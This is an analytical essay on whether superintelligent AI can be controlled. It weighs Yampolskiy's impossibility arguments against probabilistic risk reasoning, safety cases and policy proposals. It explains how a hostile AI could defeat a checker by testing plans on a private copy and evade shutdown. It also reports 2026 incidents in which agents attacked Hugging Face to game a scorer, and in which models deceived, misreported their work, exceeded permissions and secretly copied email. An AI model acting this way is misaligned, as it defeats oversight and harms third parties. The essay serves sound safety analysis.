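Aviation engineers work with explicit limits on the probability of disaster. The best-known limit is one in a billion per flight hour for each failure that could cause a fatal accident. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, failures of aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the new objective was less than one. A large airplane was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each was allotted a hundredth of the total. The US Federal Aviation Administration's official guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how manufacturers calculate the average probability per flight hour.

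Engineers call a failure this rare "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen in the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type, according to an aviation training company (Sassofia, 2024).

The limit still allows accidents. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 airplanes and each flies for 60,000 hours, a total of 60 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, a particular failure has about a 6% chance of happening anywhere in the fleet. If there were 100 possible failures, each exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about six fatal accidents. An airplane can therefore meet the standard without anyone proving that it will never crash.

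This approach does not transfer easily to superintelligence. The aviation target began with a record of accidents, and engineers can investigate each crash and fix its cause in other airplanes. No such record exists for superintelligence, and humanity might not recover from the first serious accident.

### Why a small risk might not be small enough

Yampolskiy's best case for requiring perfection starts from the premise that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity, whereas existential risks allow no second chance. *Why They Disagree* includes this premise in its reconstruction of his argument.

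Small risks also add up over time. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilization, and Yampolskiy first asks, "What's the timeframe?" The answer matters a great deal. If the risk is *p* in every year that humanity survives, the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Risk per year | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
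|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Even a constant risk of 0.1% a year makes catastrophe more likely than not within about 700 years. Reducing the risk to 0.001% a year extends that to about 69,000 years, but if the risk never falls further, catastrophe is still practically certain eventually.

This is a good argument against accepting the same annual risk forever, but it does not show that the risk has to be zero. People planning for the next 1,000 years could aim for 0.001% a year, for a total risk of about 1%. Over an unlimited future, the annual risk has to keep falling but never has to reach zero.

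### How the total can stay small forever

Suppose the risk is 1% in the first decade and halves in every decade after that. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is then at most

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + 0.125% + … = 2%.

The risk is above zero in every decade, yet humanity has at least a 98% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. This contradicts Yampolskiy's thesis that every security system eventually fails, because a system that could fail at any time may never fail.

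Risk can fall like this even if nobody improves anything. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If it has the flaw, it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in each decade until one happens. Without the flaw, it never causes one. Seen from the start, the chance of a catastrophe is 1% in the first decade, 0.5% in the second, and half as much again in each decade after that. Each decade without a catastrophe gives people more reason to believe that the flaw isn't there.

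For a superintelligence to follow this pattern, its flaws would have to appear early. If an AI is hiding bad goals until an opportunity in 50 years, 40 years of good behavior are no evidence against the flaw.

The AI would also have to stop changing, or each change would have to carry less risk than the one before. If every yearly revision had a 0.1% chance of introducing a fatal flaw, the risk would accumulate as in the table. *designing for perpetual control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related worry that even if the parts of a machine that matter for control are stable at first, hidden or cascading changes elsewhere might make the machine unsafe.

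The total risk also depends on how many superintelligences there are. If the risk from each one halves every decade but their number doubles, the total hardly changes. Hardware faults and sabotage by insiders could also keep the risk from falling below a certain level, unless people kept adding backups and improving security.

The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of a catastrophe would take more than 10^29 years to pass 50%. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old, so this distinction between "eventually" and "never" has little practical importance.

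### A system that searches for the flaw

These calculations and the aviation limits both treat catastrophes as accidents. According to Sassofia (2023), the "events" that engineers consider include gusts, icing, lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage. A superintelligence that wanted to escape would be more like a saboteur, because it would look for the rare conditions under which its controls fail.

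Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful plan in a billion. If a careless AI submitted 1,000 random harmful plans a day, one would get through about every 2,700 years. A hostile AI with its own copy of the checker could try a billion plans in private and submit only one that passed. It would have a 63% chance of finding such a plan, or 95% if it tried three billion. The checker has the same error rate in both cases but offers almost no protection in the second.

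Yampolskiy argues that defenders of a general AI have to secure an infinite space, while attackers need only one way in. He adds that every new safety mechanism introduces new vulnerabilities. However, attackers still have to find a way in, and a deliberate search can fail. For example, a common type of encryption uses a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Someone who tried a billion billion keys every second for a year would have about a one in 10 trillion chance of finding the right one. Strong encryption is still not enough to keep data safe, because in practice attackers steal the key or exploit a mistake in the surrounding software.

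Operators can make the search harder by keeping the AI from getting a copy of the checker and shutting it down permanently the first time they catch it submitting a harmful plan. If each harmful plan had a one in 1,000 chance of getting through, the AI's overall chance of success would also be one in 1,000, however many plans it had ready, because it would be shut down if the first one failed. This doesn't work if the AI can build an accurate imitation of the checker and test its plans on that, as a superintelligence might be able to do.

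A limit without exceptions gives a hostile AI fewer weaknesses to exploit. For example, if a medical pump's daily limit is built into its hardware, no sequence of commands will make the pump exceed it. The AI would have to violate an assumption behind the limit, such as by persuading a nurse to install a second pump.

Designers can also try to build an AI whose goals give it no reason to escape. Suppose they have a 2% chance of creating a hostile AI by mistake, and a hostile AI would have a 25% chance of defeating every control. The chance of disaster is then 0.5%. Nobody knows the real figures for a superintelligence, and its chance of defeating every control might be close to 100%. The chance of disaster would then be about 2%, and almost all the protection would come from getting the AI's goals right.

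### The perpetual safety machine

In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to perpetual motion, likening it to creating "a perpetual safety machine". *Why They Disagree* used several language models to extract the full argument, which is condensed below.

1. Perpetual motion machines are impossible, and permanent control of a superintelligence would require a perpetual safety machine.
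2. It would also require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and none ever has.
3. AI systems will keep modifying themselves and dealing with malicious people, and an existential failure would be final.
4. Formal verification never reaches 100% certainty, and a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it can last.
5. Therefore nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and the control problem is effectively unsolvable in the long run.

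The analogy in step 1 is weak. As *designing for perpetual control* explains, a perpetual motion machine has to keep moving and doing work without drawing energy from outside, which the law of conservation of energy forbids. That law covers every possible machine, but no known law of nature similarly guarantees that safety will eventually fail.

The law also allows machines to run for a very long time with help. A watermill can work for centuries if the river keeps flowing and somebody repairs the wheel. Similarly, a safety system might last if people kept inspecting and repairing it. At most, the analogy rules out a system that stays safe without any upkeep. A superintelligence could deceive the inspectors, though, so upkeep might fail for a reason unrelated to the law.

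Step 2 sets a stricter standard than safety requires. Most bugs, such as a misspelled menu, are harmless, and a safeguard can prevent harm from a bug that would otherwise be dangerous. The problem in step 4 is that an AI could leave instructions on a website and read them later, and a check of its own files would miss them. A restriction on the AI's permissions would still apply to whatever it did after reading them. It would not apply to a copy running on somebody else's computer, so it would also have to prevent the AI from copying itself.

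Step 5 concludes from the lack of a guarantee that the problem is unsolvable. Extinction is permanent, but that would justify the conclusion only if every risk above zero were unacceptable. A total risk of 2% may well be unacceptable, but a total risk of one in a trillion would also fall short of a guarantee.

*Why They Disagree* compares Yampolskiy's argument with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the risk manageable. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The analysis traces their disagreement to three questions:

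- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace?
- Could good AI systems contain the damage done by rogue ones?
- Will people find countermeasures in time, as they have with earlier technologies, when a failure might be final?

LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining its design over decades, without first discovering a general principle of safety. If he is right about all three questions, people will survive the early failures and learn from them, so the risk can fall. If Yampolskiy is right, the fatal failure may come before anyone has learned enough. Koçak and her colleagues, who carried out the analysis, do not judge which argument is sound. They describe the three questions, none of which is mathematical, as researchable.

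### Training that never reaches zero

A recent theorem about language models is a good example of the gap between "not zero" and "not safe". Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, study training that makes a model's outputs more or less likely without making any of them impossible. One common form of this training changes probabilities according to

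new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*),

where *r* is the reward for an output and β is the strength of the training. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The exponential factor is never zero, so any harmful output that was possible before training is still possible afterwards.

The theorem does not give the probability of a harmful answer. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful before training, and that harmful answers get a reward of −1 and all others get 0. The theorem applies equally to training with β = 2, which reduces the share of harmful answers to about 0.14%, and to training with β = 20, which reduces it to about two in 100 billion.

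Whether two in 100 billion is negligible depends on how people use the model. If it gives a billion answers a day, it will produce a harmful one about every seven weeks. This hardly matters if the harmful answer is a rude remark, but it matters a great deal if one could start an irreversible attack. The figure is also an average, and a malicious user might find a question that is far more likely to get a harmful answer.

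Developers can make some outputs impossible. For example, they can let a model choose only among its 50 most likely next words, which gives every other word a probability of exactly zero. The theorem does not cover such restrictions, as Dutt and colleagues acknowledge. But this restriction excludes words only for being unlikely, so the model could still give a harmful answer made of likely words.

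Dutt and colleagues also claim that if a filter can query the model only a limited number of times, some harm will always get through. This is false if the filter may return a fixed refusal, because it could refuse every time. If it has to choose among the model's own answers, the claim is true, but the remaining risk can be tiny. Suppose a filter recognizes harm perfectly and chooses from four independent answers, each with a 1% chance of being harmful. It lets harm through only if all four are harmful, and the chance of that is one in 100 million.

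The filters in their experiments did much worse. Dutt and colleagues gave models prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and let each filter query the model up to 64 times per prompt. The table shows the share of answers they classified as harmful when the filter picked the answer that looked least risky.

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
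| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret the leveling off as a "harm floor" above zero. But the share was still falling by two or three percentage points between 16 and 64 queries, both with this filter and with the two others for which they list figures. They also classified answers by looking for keywords and refusals instead of asking people to judge them. The experiments show that simple filters miss a great deal, but not that better filters must do so too. Dutt and colleagues say that their results do not mean that alignment is impossible or that existing systems are inevitably unsafe.

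### What a safety case could establish

If developers cannot offer a guarantee, they can still argue that the risk is low enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

For example, a company might want to use an AI for one year to suggest new medicines. In its safety case, the company could claim that the chance of the AI causing a disaster in that year is below one in 100,000. To support this, it might argue that the AI has no connection to the outside world, that chemists review every suggestion, and that they would recognize a dangerous compound. It would need evidence for each claim, such as the results of attempts by outside experts to break the isolation or to slip a dangerous compound past the chemists.

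If the evidence were good, the safety case could justify using that AI in that laboratory for that year. It would not cover a new version of the AI, or the same version with internet access. When the year ended, the company would have to make the case again. To keep the total risk bounded over many renewals, the yearly risk would have to fall over time. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether to build the system at all, because no technical argument can settle those questions.

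The argument may also be wrong. Suppose a safety case concludes that the risk is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.1%, a million times the figure in the safety case. Refining the calculation would make almost no difference, but a second argument based on different evidence could help much more. If it also had a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, and the two mistakes were independent, the chance that both arguments were wrong would be one in 10,000.

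A 2026 incident shows that an assumption about isolation can fail. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI responded by tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired behavior, while it strengthened its safeguards.

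Any safety case that relied on those tests being isolated would have failed at that point. But a written argument would have let the developers see which of their other conclusions depended on the same assumption. OpenAI could also correct its mistake because the failure was survivable. Developers of a superintelligence might not get that chance, so they would need strong evidence for their assumptions before switching it on. Most of that evidence would have to come from less capable systems, which may not fail in the same ways.

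## What the arguments imply about AI risk and policy

People have drawn four practical conclusions from the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence. Even if the claim is true, each conclusion needs further premises.

| Conclusion | Further premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe is nearly certain | Somebody will build a superintelligence, it will do great harm if nobody controls it, and nobody will be able to stop it |
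| Nobody should build a superintelligence without a proof of control | Weaker evidence is never enough, the benefits do not justify the risk, and everyone able to build one will comply |
| Safety research is futile | Only a complete solution is worth having |
| Effort should move from solving alignment to limiting and managing AI systems | People can notice failures and repair them in time, and this does more good than further work on alignment |

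### From uncontrolled to catastrophic

*There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of Yampolskiy's 2024 book, quotes his warning of "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". The event he considers almost guaranteed is the development of superintelligence, not a catastrophe, and he adds that the outcome "could be prosperity or extinction".

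Yampolskiy and Hunt, writing in *Nautilus*, think it "all but certain" that general AI will escape human control before long if companies keep developing it. They write that even the best AI people can hope for amounts to Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber".

A superintelligence that escaped human control might still look after people well. Yampolskiy writes in his 2020 preprint that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that the superintelligence decides everything.

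Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, an 80% chance that it escapes control, a 50% chance that it would then attempt something disastrous, and an 80% chance that nobody could stop it. The chance of catastrophe is then about 29%. A proof that every superintelligence escapes control would raise the second figure to 100%, but the chance of catastrophe only to 36%. These figures are invented, and somebody more pessimistic would choose higher ones. But the chance of catastrophe could exceed 95% only if each of the other three chances did too, and a theorem about control cannot show that they do.

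Yampolskiy argues that an uncontrolled AI would be dangerous because safe designs are a tiny minority of the infinitely many possible minds, and the first general AI will in effect be a random draw from those that are easiest to make. He concludes that the chance of getting a safe one by luck is "infinitely small". Neither this argument nor Yao's argument about randomly chosen networks accounts for developers selecting what they build, although developers cannot yet see clearly what a model has learned.

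Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid unsafe designs, but only when customers would notice the failure and survive it. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that if one badly designed domestic robot cooked the family cat for dinner, the whole domestic robot industry would go out of business.

People might also be able to intervene after losing control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether they could stop a superintelligence by withholding resources, keeping the economy dependent on human workers, denying it access to weapons, or switching it off. It finds none of these promising, because a superintelligence could obtain resources without human help, hack its way to weapons, and prepare for a shutdown in advance. These are reasonable worries about what a very capable system could do, but they do not depend on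 the halting problem being undecidable. They also do not apply to interventions before a superintelligence exists, which the paper treats separately.

LeCun is more optimistic about defenses. According to *Why They Disagree*, he expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and to have it block the other AI's messages like a spam filter. Whether defensive systems would keep up with the most capable attacker is an empirical question.

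### Waiting for a proof of control

The publisher's announcement says that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book* reported this as a call for researchers, companies and governments to stop developing AI. Yampolskiy's own papers are milder and recommend considering limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI. In *Nautilus*, he and Hunt call for a pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Großmann quotes, wants all AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved.

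These proposals would have similar effects this year, but their effects could differ greatly later. The institute's ban could eventually end if alignment is solvable, while waiting for a proof of control means never building a superintelligence if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control one.

A ban also works only if everyone capable of building a superintelligence obeys it. An impossibility proof might encourage compliance. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who says people would find it easier to agree not to build dangerous systems if they learned that alignment was impossible, since nobody wants an unaligned system. Yampolskiy adds that even malicious people could not fully exploit an uncontrollable AI.

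But the proof would have to rule out more than perfect control. Suppose a government's advisers report that a guarantee is impossible but they can keep the risk of losing control to 5%. A leader who fears that a rival will build a superintelligence first might accept that risk, and a proof that perfect control is impossible would give no reason to refuse. Evidence that the risk was really 60% would be much more persuasive.

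### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy says that anyone who claims the control problem is solvable has the burden of proof, and should ideally provide a working method. That burden concerns what people should believe, but he and Hunt also want to limit what companies may do, by requiring them to show that their AI products are safe.

The lack of a proof that superintelligent AI can be controlled is a weak reason to believe that it cannot be. If nobody has proved control either possible or impossible, the question is open. Yampolskiy writes that the only way to disprove his findings definitively is to prove that AI safety is at least theoretically possible. But an argument also fails if one of its steps does not follow, even if nobody has proved the opposite conclusion.

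He also thinks researchers should establish that the problem is solvable before they spend resources on it. But researchers often cannot establish this in advance. Mathematicians looked for a proof of Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years without knowing whether one existed.

The case for requiring companies to show that their products are safe is much stronger, and it does not depend on any impossibility result. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Justifying this rule did not require a proof that safe drugs are impossible. The rule makes sense because the company knows the most about the drug and profits from it, while patients bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. The same reasons apply to AI companies, and an AI catastrophe could also harm people who had never used AI.

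A drug regulator asks for good evidence of safety, not proof that the drug will never kill anyone. Yampolskiy and Hunt demand more. They write that "only probabilistic confidence" is not acceptable when the stakes are so high, but also that people can have only probabilistic confidence in mathematicians' proofs. By their standard, a company could not release a superintelligence even if it had a correct proof that the system was under control. Their test therefore amounts to a ban, and they would need to defend it as one.

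Großmann discusses a less demanding kind of proof, called Guaranteed Safe AI. Developers would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a program that verifies that the AI meets the specification. The result would be a numerical limit on the risk. He points out that this limit would hold only if the specification and the model were good enough, and that such a model is hard to build for an open and changing environment. A regulator who received such a proof would still have to judge its assumptions.

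Impossibility results can help regulators decide which claims to distrust. If a company claims that its scanner recognizes every dangerous program and never blocks a safe one, the regulator can reject the claim without examining the scanner. The theorems do not rule out a scanner that blocks every program it cannot verify, so someone has to examine the code to check a claim of that kind.

Yampolskiy and Hunt also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a new technology needs positive evidence of safety before people use it. One objection is that people will die during the delay from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. They answer that there is no hurry, and cite the philosopher Toby Ord's view that decisions about existential risk should take account of humanity's entire future. If that future could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would use up only one hundred-millionth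 of it, and even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify the wait. This is a powerful argument for anyone who gives future people that much weight, provided that developers would use the ten years to reduce the risk, but the delay would require a great sacrifice from people who are ill now.

### Whether safety research is futile

CSER argued that the 2021 containment paper does not justify moving resources away from formal verification and AI safety research, because researchers can still prove things about particular programs. It said many popular accounts of the paper suggested that nobody could design complex AI without unintended consequences, a claim that would require that shift if it were true.

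Yampolskiy writes that his results should not be an excuse for AI safety researchers to "give up and surrender", and he calls for more people and funding for their work. He points out that Gödel's theorem did not make mathematicians stop working.

Yampolskiy thinks some safety research will fail. In 2023, OpenAI promised to use at least 20% of its computing power to try to solve the alignment problem within four years. Yampolskiy and Hunt wrote that this was impossible. They said they would support the company if it stopped developing more powerful language models and devoted all its computing power to aligning AI with limited capabilities. So they objected partly to OpenAI building more powerful models while it worked on alignment.

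Partial progress can be extremely valuable when the stakes are high. Suppose $1 billion of research reduces the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9%. With 8 billion people alive, this would save 80 million lives on average, at $12.50 each. The research would fall far short of a solution, but few other uses of the money would do as much good. Research could also do harm if it made a company confident enough to build a dangerous system that it would otherwise have avoided.

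An impossibility proof can also help researchers decide what to study. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who says that if somebody proves that one kind of method cannot solve a problem, people should look carefully at other kinds. They should also ask whether the proof covers every possible approach. For example, the proof that no checker can judge every program is a reason to study how to write programs that a checker can judge.

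### Managing AI instead of solving alignment

Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, instead concludes from the limits on verification that people should stop treating alignment as a problem they can solve once and for all, and put more effort into monitoring AI's effects on society and responding to harm. He sees value in alignment research, but warns that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures people need now.

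Part of his case would stand even if checking AI systems were easy. He says people's values differ and change, and that AI may change them. For example, people who use AI every day may gradually become more willing to let it make decisions. A system that once made too many decisions on its own might then count as aligned, because it had helped change the standard.

He also argues that aligned systems can produce bad results together. He cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which organizations of several AI agents were better at achieving business goals than single agents but worse on ethical criteria. A system can also cause harm through its effect on the data it learns from. If a program sends more police to one district, they will record more crime there, and the program may then send still more police. Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that this process can run out of control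 even when the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

These examples support Großmann's claim that alignment is not sufficient, but they do not show that it is unnecessary.

Großmann's proposal works best when society can survive the first failure. He imagines AI agents flooding a public office with applications, and developers and officials working together to limit the damage. If they need a month to find a remedy, the office will have a backlog, but they might not have a month if a superintelligence had seized control of a country's infrastructure. For the most dangerous systems, Großmann's own arguments that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm and that rare failures can spread are reasons to restrict what companies build as well as manage the results. Governments could do both by banning the most powerful systems and continuously supervising the others.

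Yampolskiy suggests one such restriction, which is to build a collection of powerful narrow systems instead of a single general AI. Each would be easier to control, and together they could do much of what a general AI would do. However, Großmann's examples suggest that systems that are safe individually might behave badly as a group. The plan would also fail if a general AI were so much more useful that somebody built one anyway.

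The publisher's announcement adds a proposal to classify every AI as controllable or uncontrollable. Even if Rice's theorem rules out a perfect classification, regulators could treat every doubtful case as uncontrollable.

### Reception

Most of the published response to Yampolskiy's *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (Chapman & Hall, 2024) is press coverage and publicity. The book seems to have received few, if any, scholarly reviews, and philosophers and computer scientists seem to have written few detailed replies to its claim that control as a whole is impossible. The narrower containment theorem has attracted more technical criticism, such as the replies by CSER and Fox.

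Some of the most direct criticism of Yampolskiy is on the forum LessWrong, where von Wendt and Ellen summarized his 2022 paper. One commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence would be a severe problem but said the arguments proved nothing about impossibility. The commenter said the arguments depended on unusual meanings of words, and that the summary dismissed, without argument, everything between explicit and delegated control. Linda Linsefors thought the summary emphasized some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. She expected the post to make people less interested in Yampolskiy's work.

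Recent papers use this literature selectively. Großmann's discussion of verification and monitoring relies on Alfonseca and colleagues, Agarwal and Yao, and does not mention Yampolskiy. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey of AI risk skepticism that Yampolskiy co-wrote, but that citation is not an assessment of his proofs.

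*Why They Disagree* does not assess Yampolskiy's reasoning. It identified 209 conclusions about existential risk in interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. If Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, as the analysis found, a better proof about programs in general would probably not settle their dispute.

### The incidents of 2026

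In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, describes what they did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

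Because of a mistake in the evaluation, many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Großmann quotes one agent that recognized the attack as "outside intended scope" but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

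METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to analyze it, and they say the AI was often unreliable. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, although the scale of the incident is not in doubt.

The attack shows that a leading AI company failed to contain its own systems, but it does not show that containment is impossible. The agents were not superintelligent, and the failure had particular causes that OpenAI could have avoided, including the impossible tasks. The undecidability theorems would be just as true if the evaluation had gone perfectly. A long series of serious failures would be much better evidence of a fundamental obstacle if they continued at the same rate however much developers improved their safeguards.

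The incident bears on the further premises about catastrophe. It shows that AI can do harm without being hostile to anyone, by pursuing a task too persistently. It also weakens the hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. METR found that the vast majority of agents using the message board at the time of the attack took part in it. About 500 of the agents that exchanged messages did not join, but they did not necessarily refuse.

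People were also slow to notice the attack. It took place from July 11 to 13, and IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity only on July 19. The six-day delay was survivable in this case. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

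Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI canceled the model's planned October release after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The tests were useful despite being imperfect, but they could catch only behavior that appeared during testing, and OpenAI both set the bar and decided whether the model had met it.

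*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that the cases involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The number of known incidents at any time may therefore be a poor guide to how many have occurred.

On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behavior came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If that is right, it is a small example of Yampolskiy's claim that safety measures can create new problems, though not of his stronger claim that they always do.

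Hindustan Times also reports Russell's view that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. In September, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The word "reliably" means that control, under this definition, does not require a perfect guarantee.

Suspicions that a superintelligence is at work can be wrong. In November, after technical failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, the US homeland security secretary said that a contact of his believed superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the causes appear to have been a network-capacity issue at Microsoft, a software bug at the bank and a router installation at the aviation agency.
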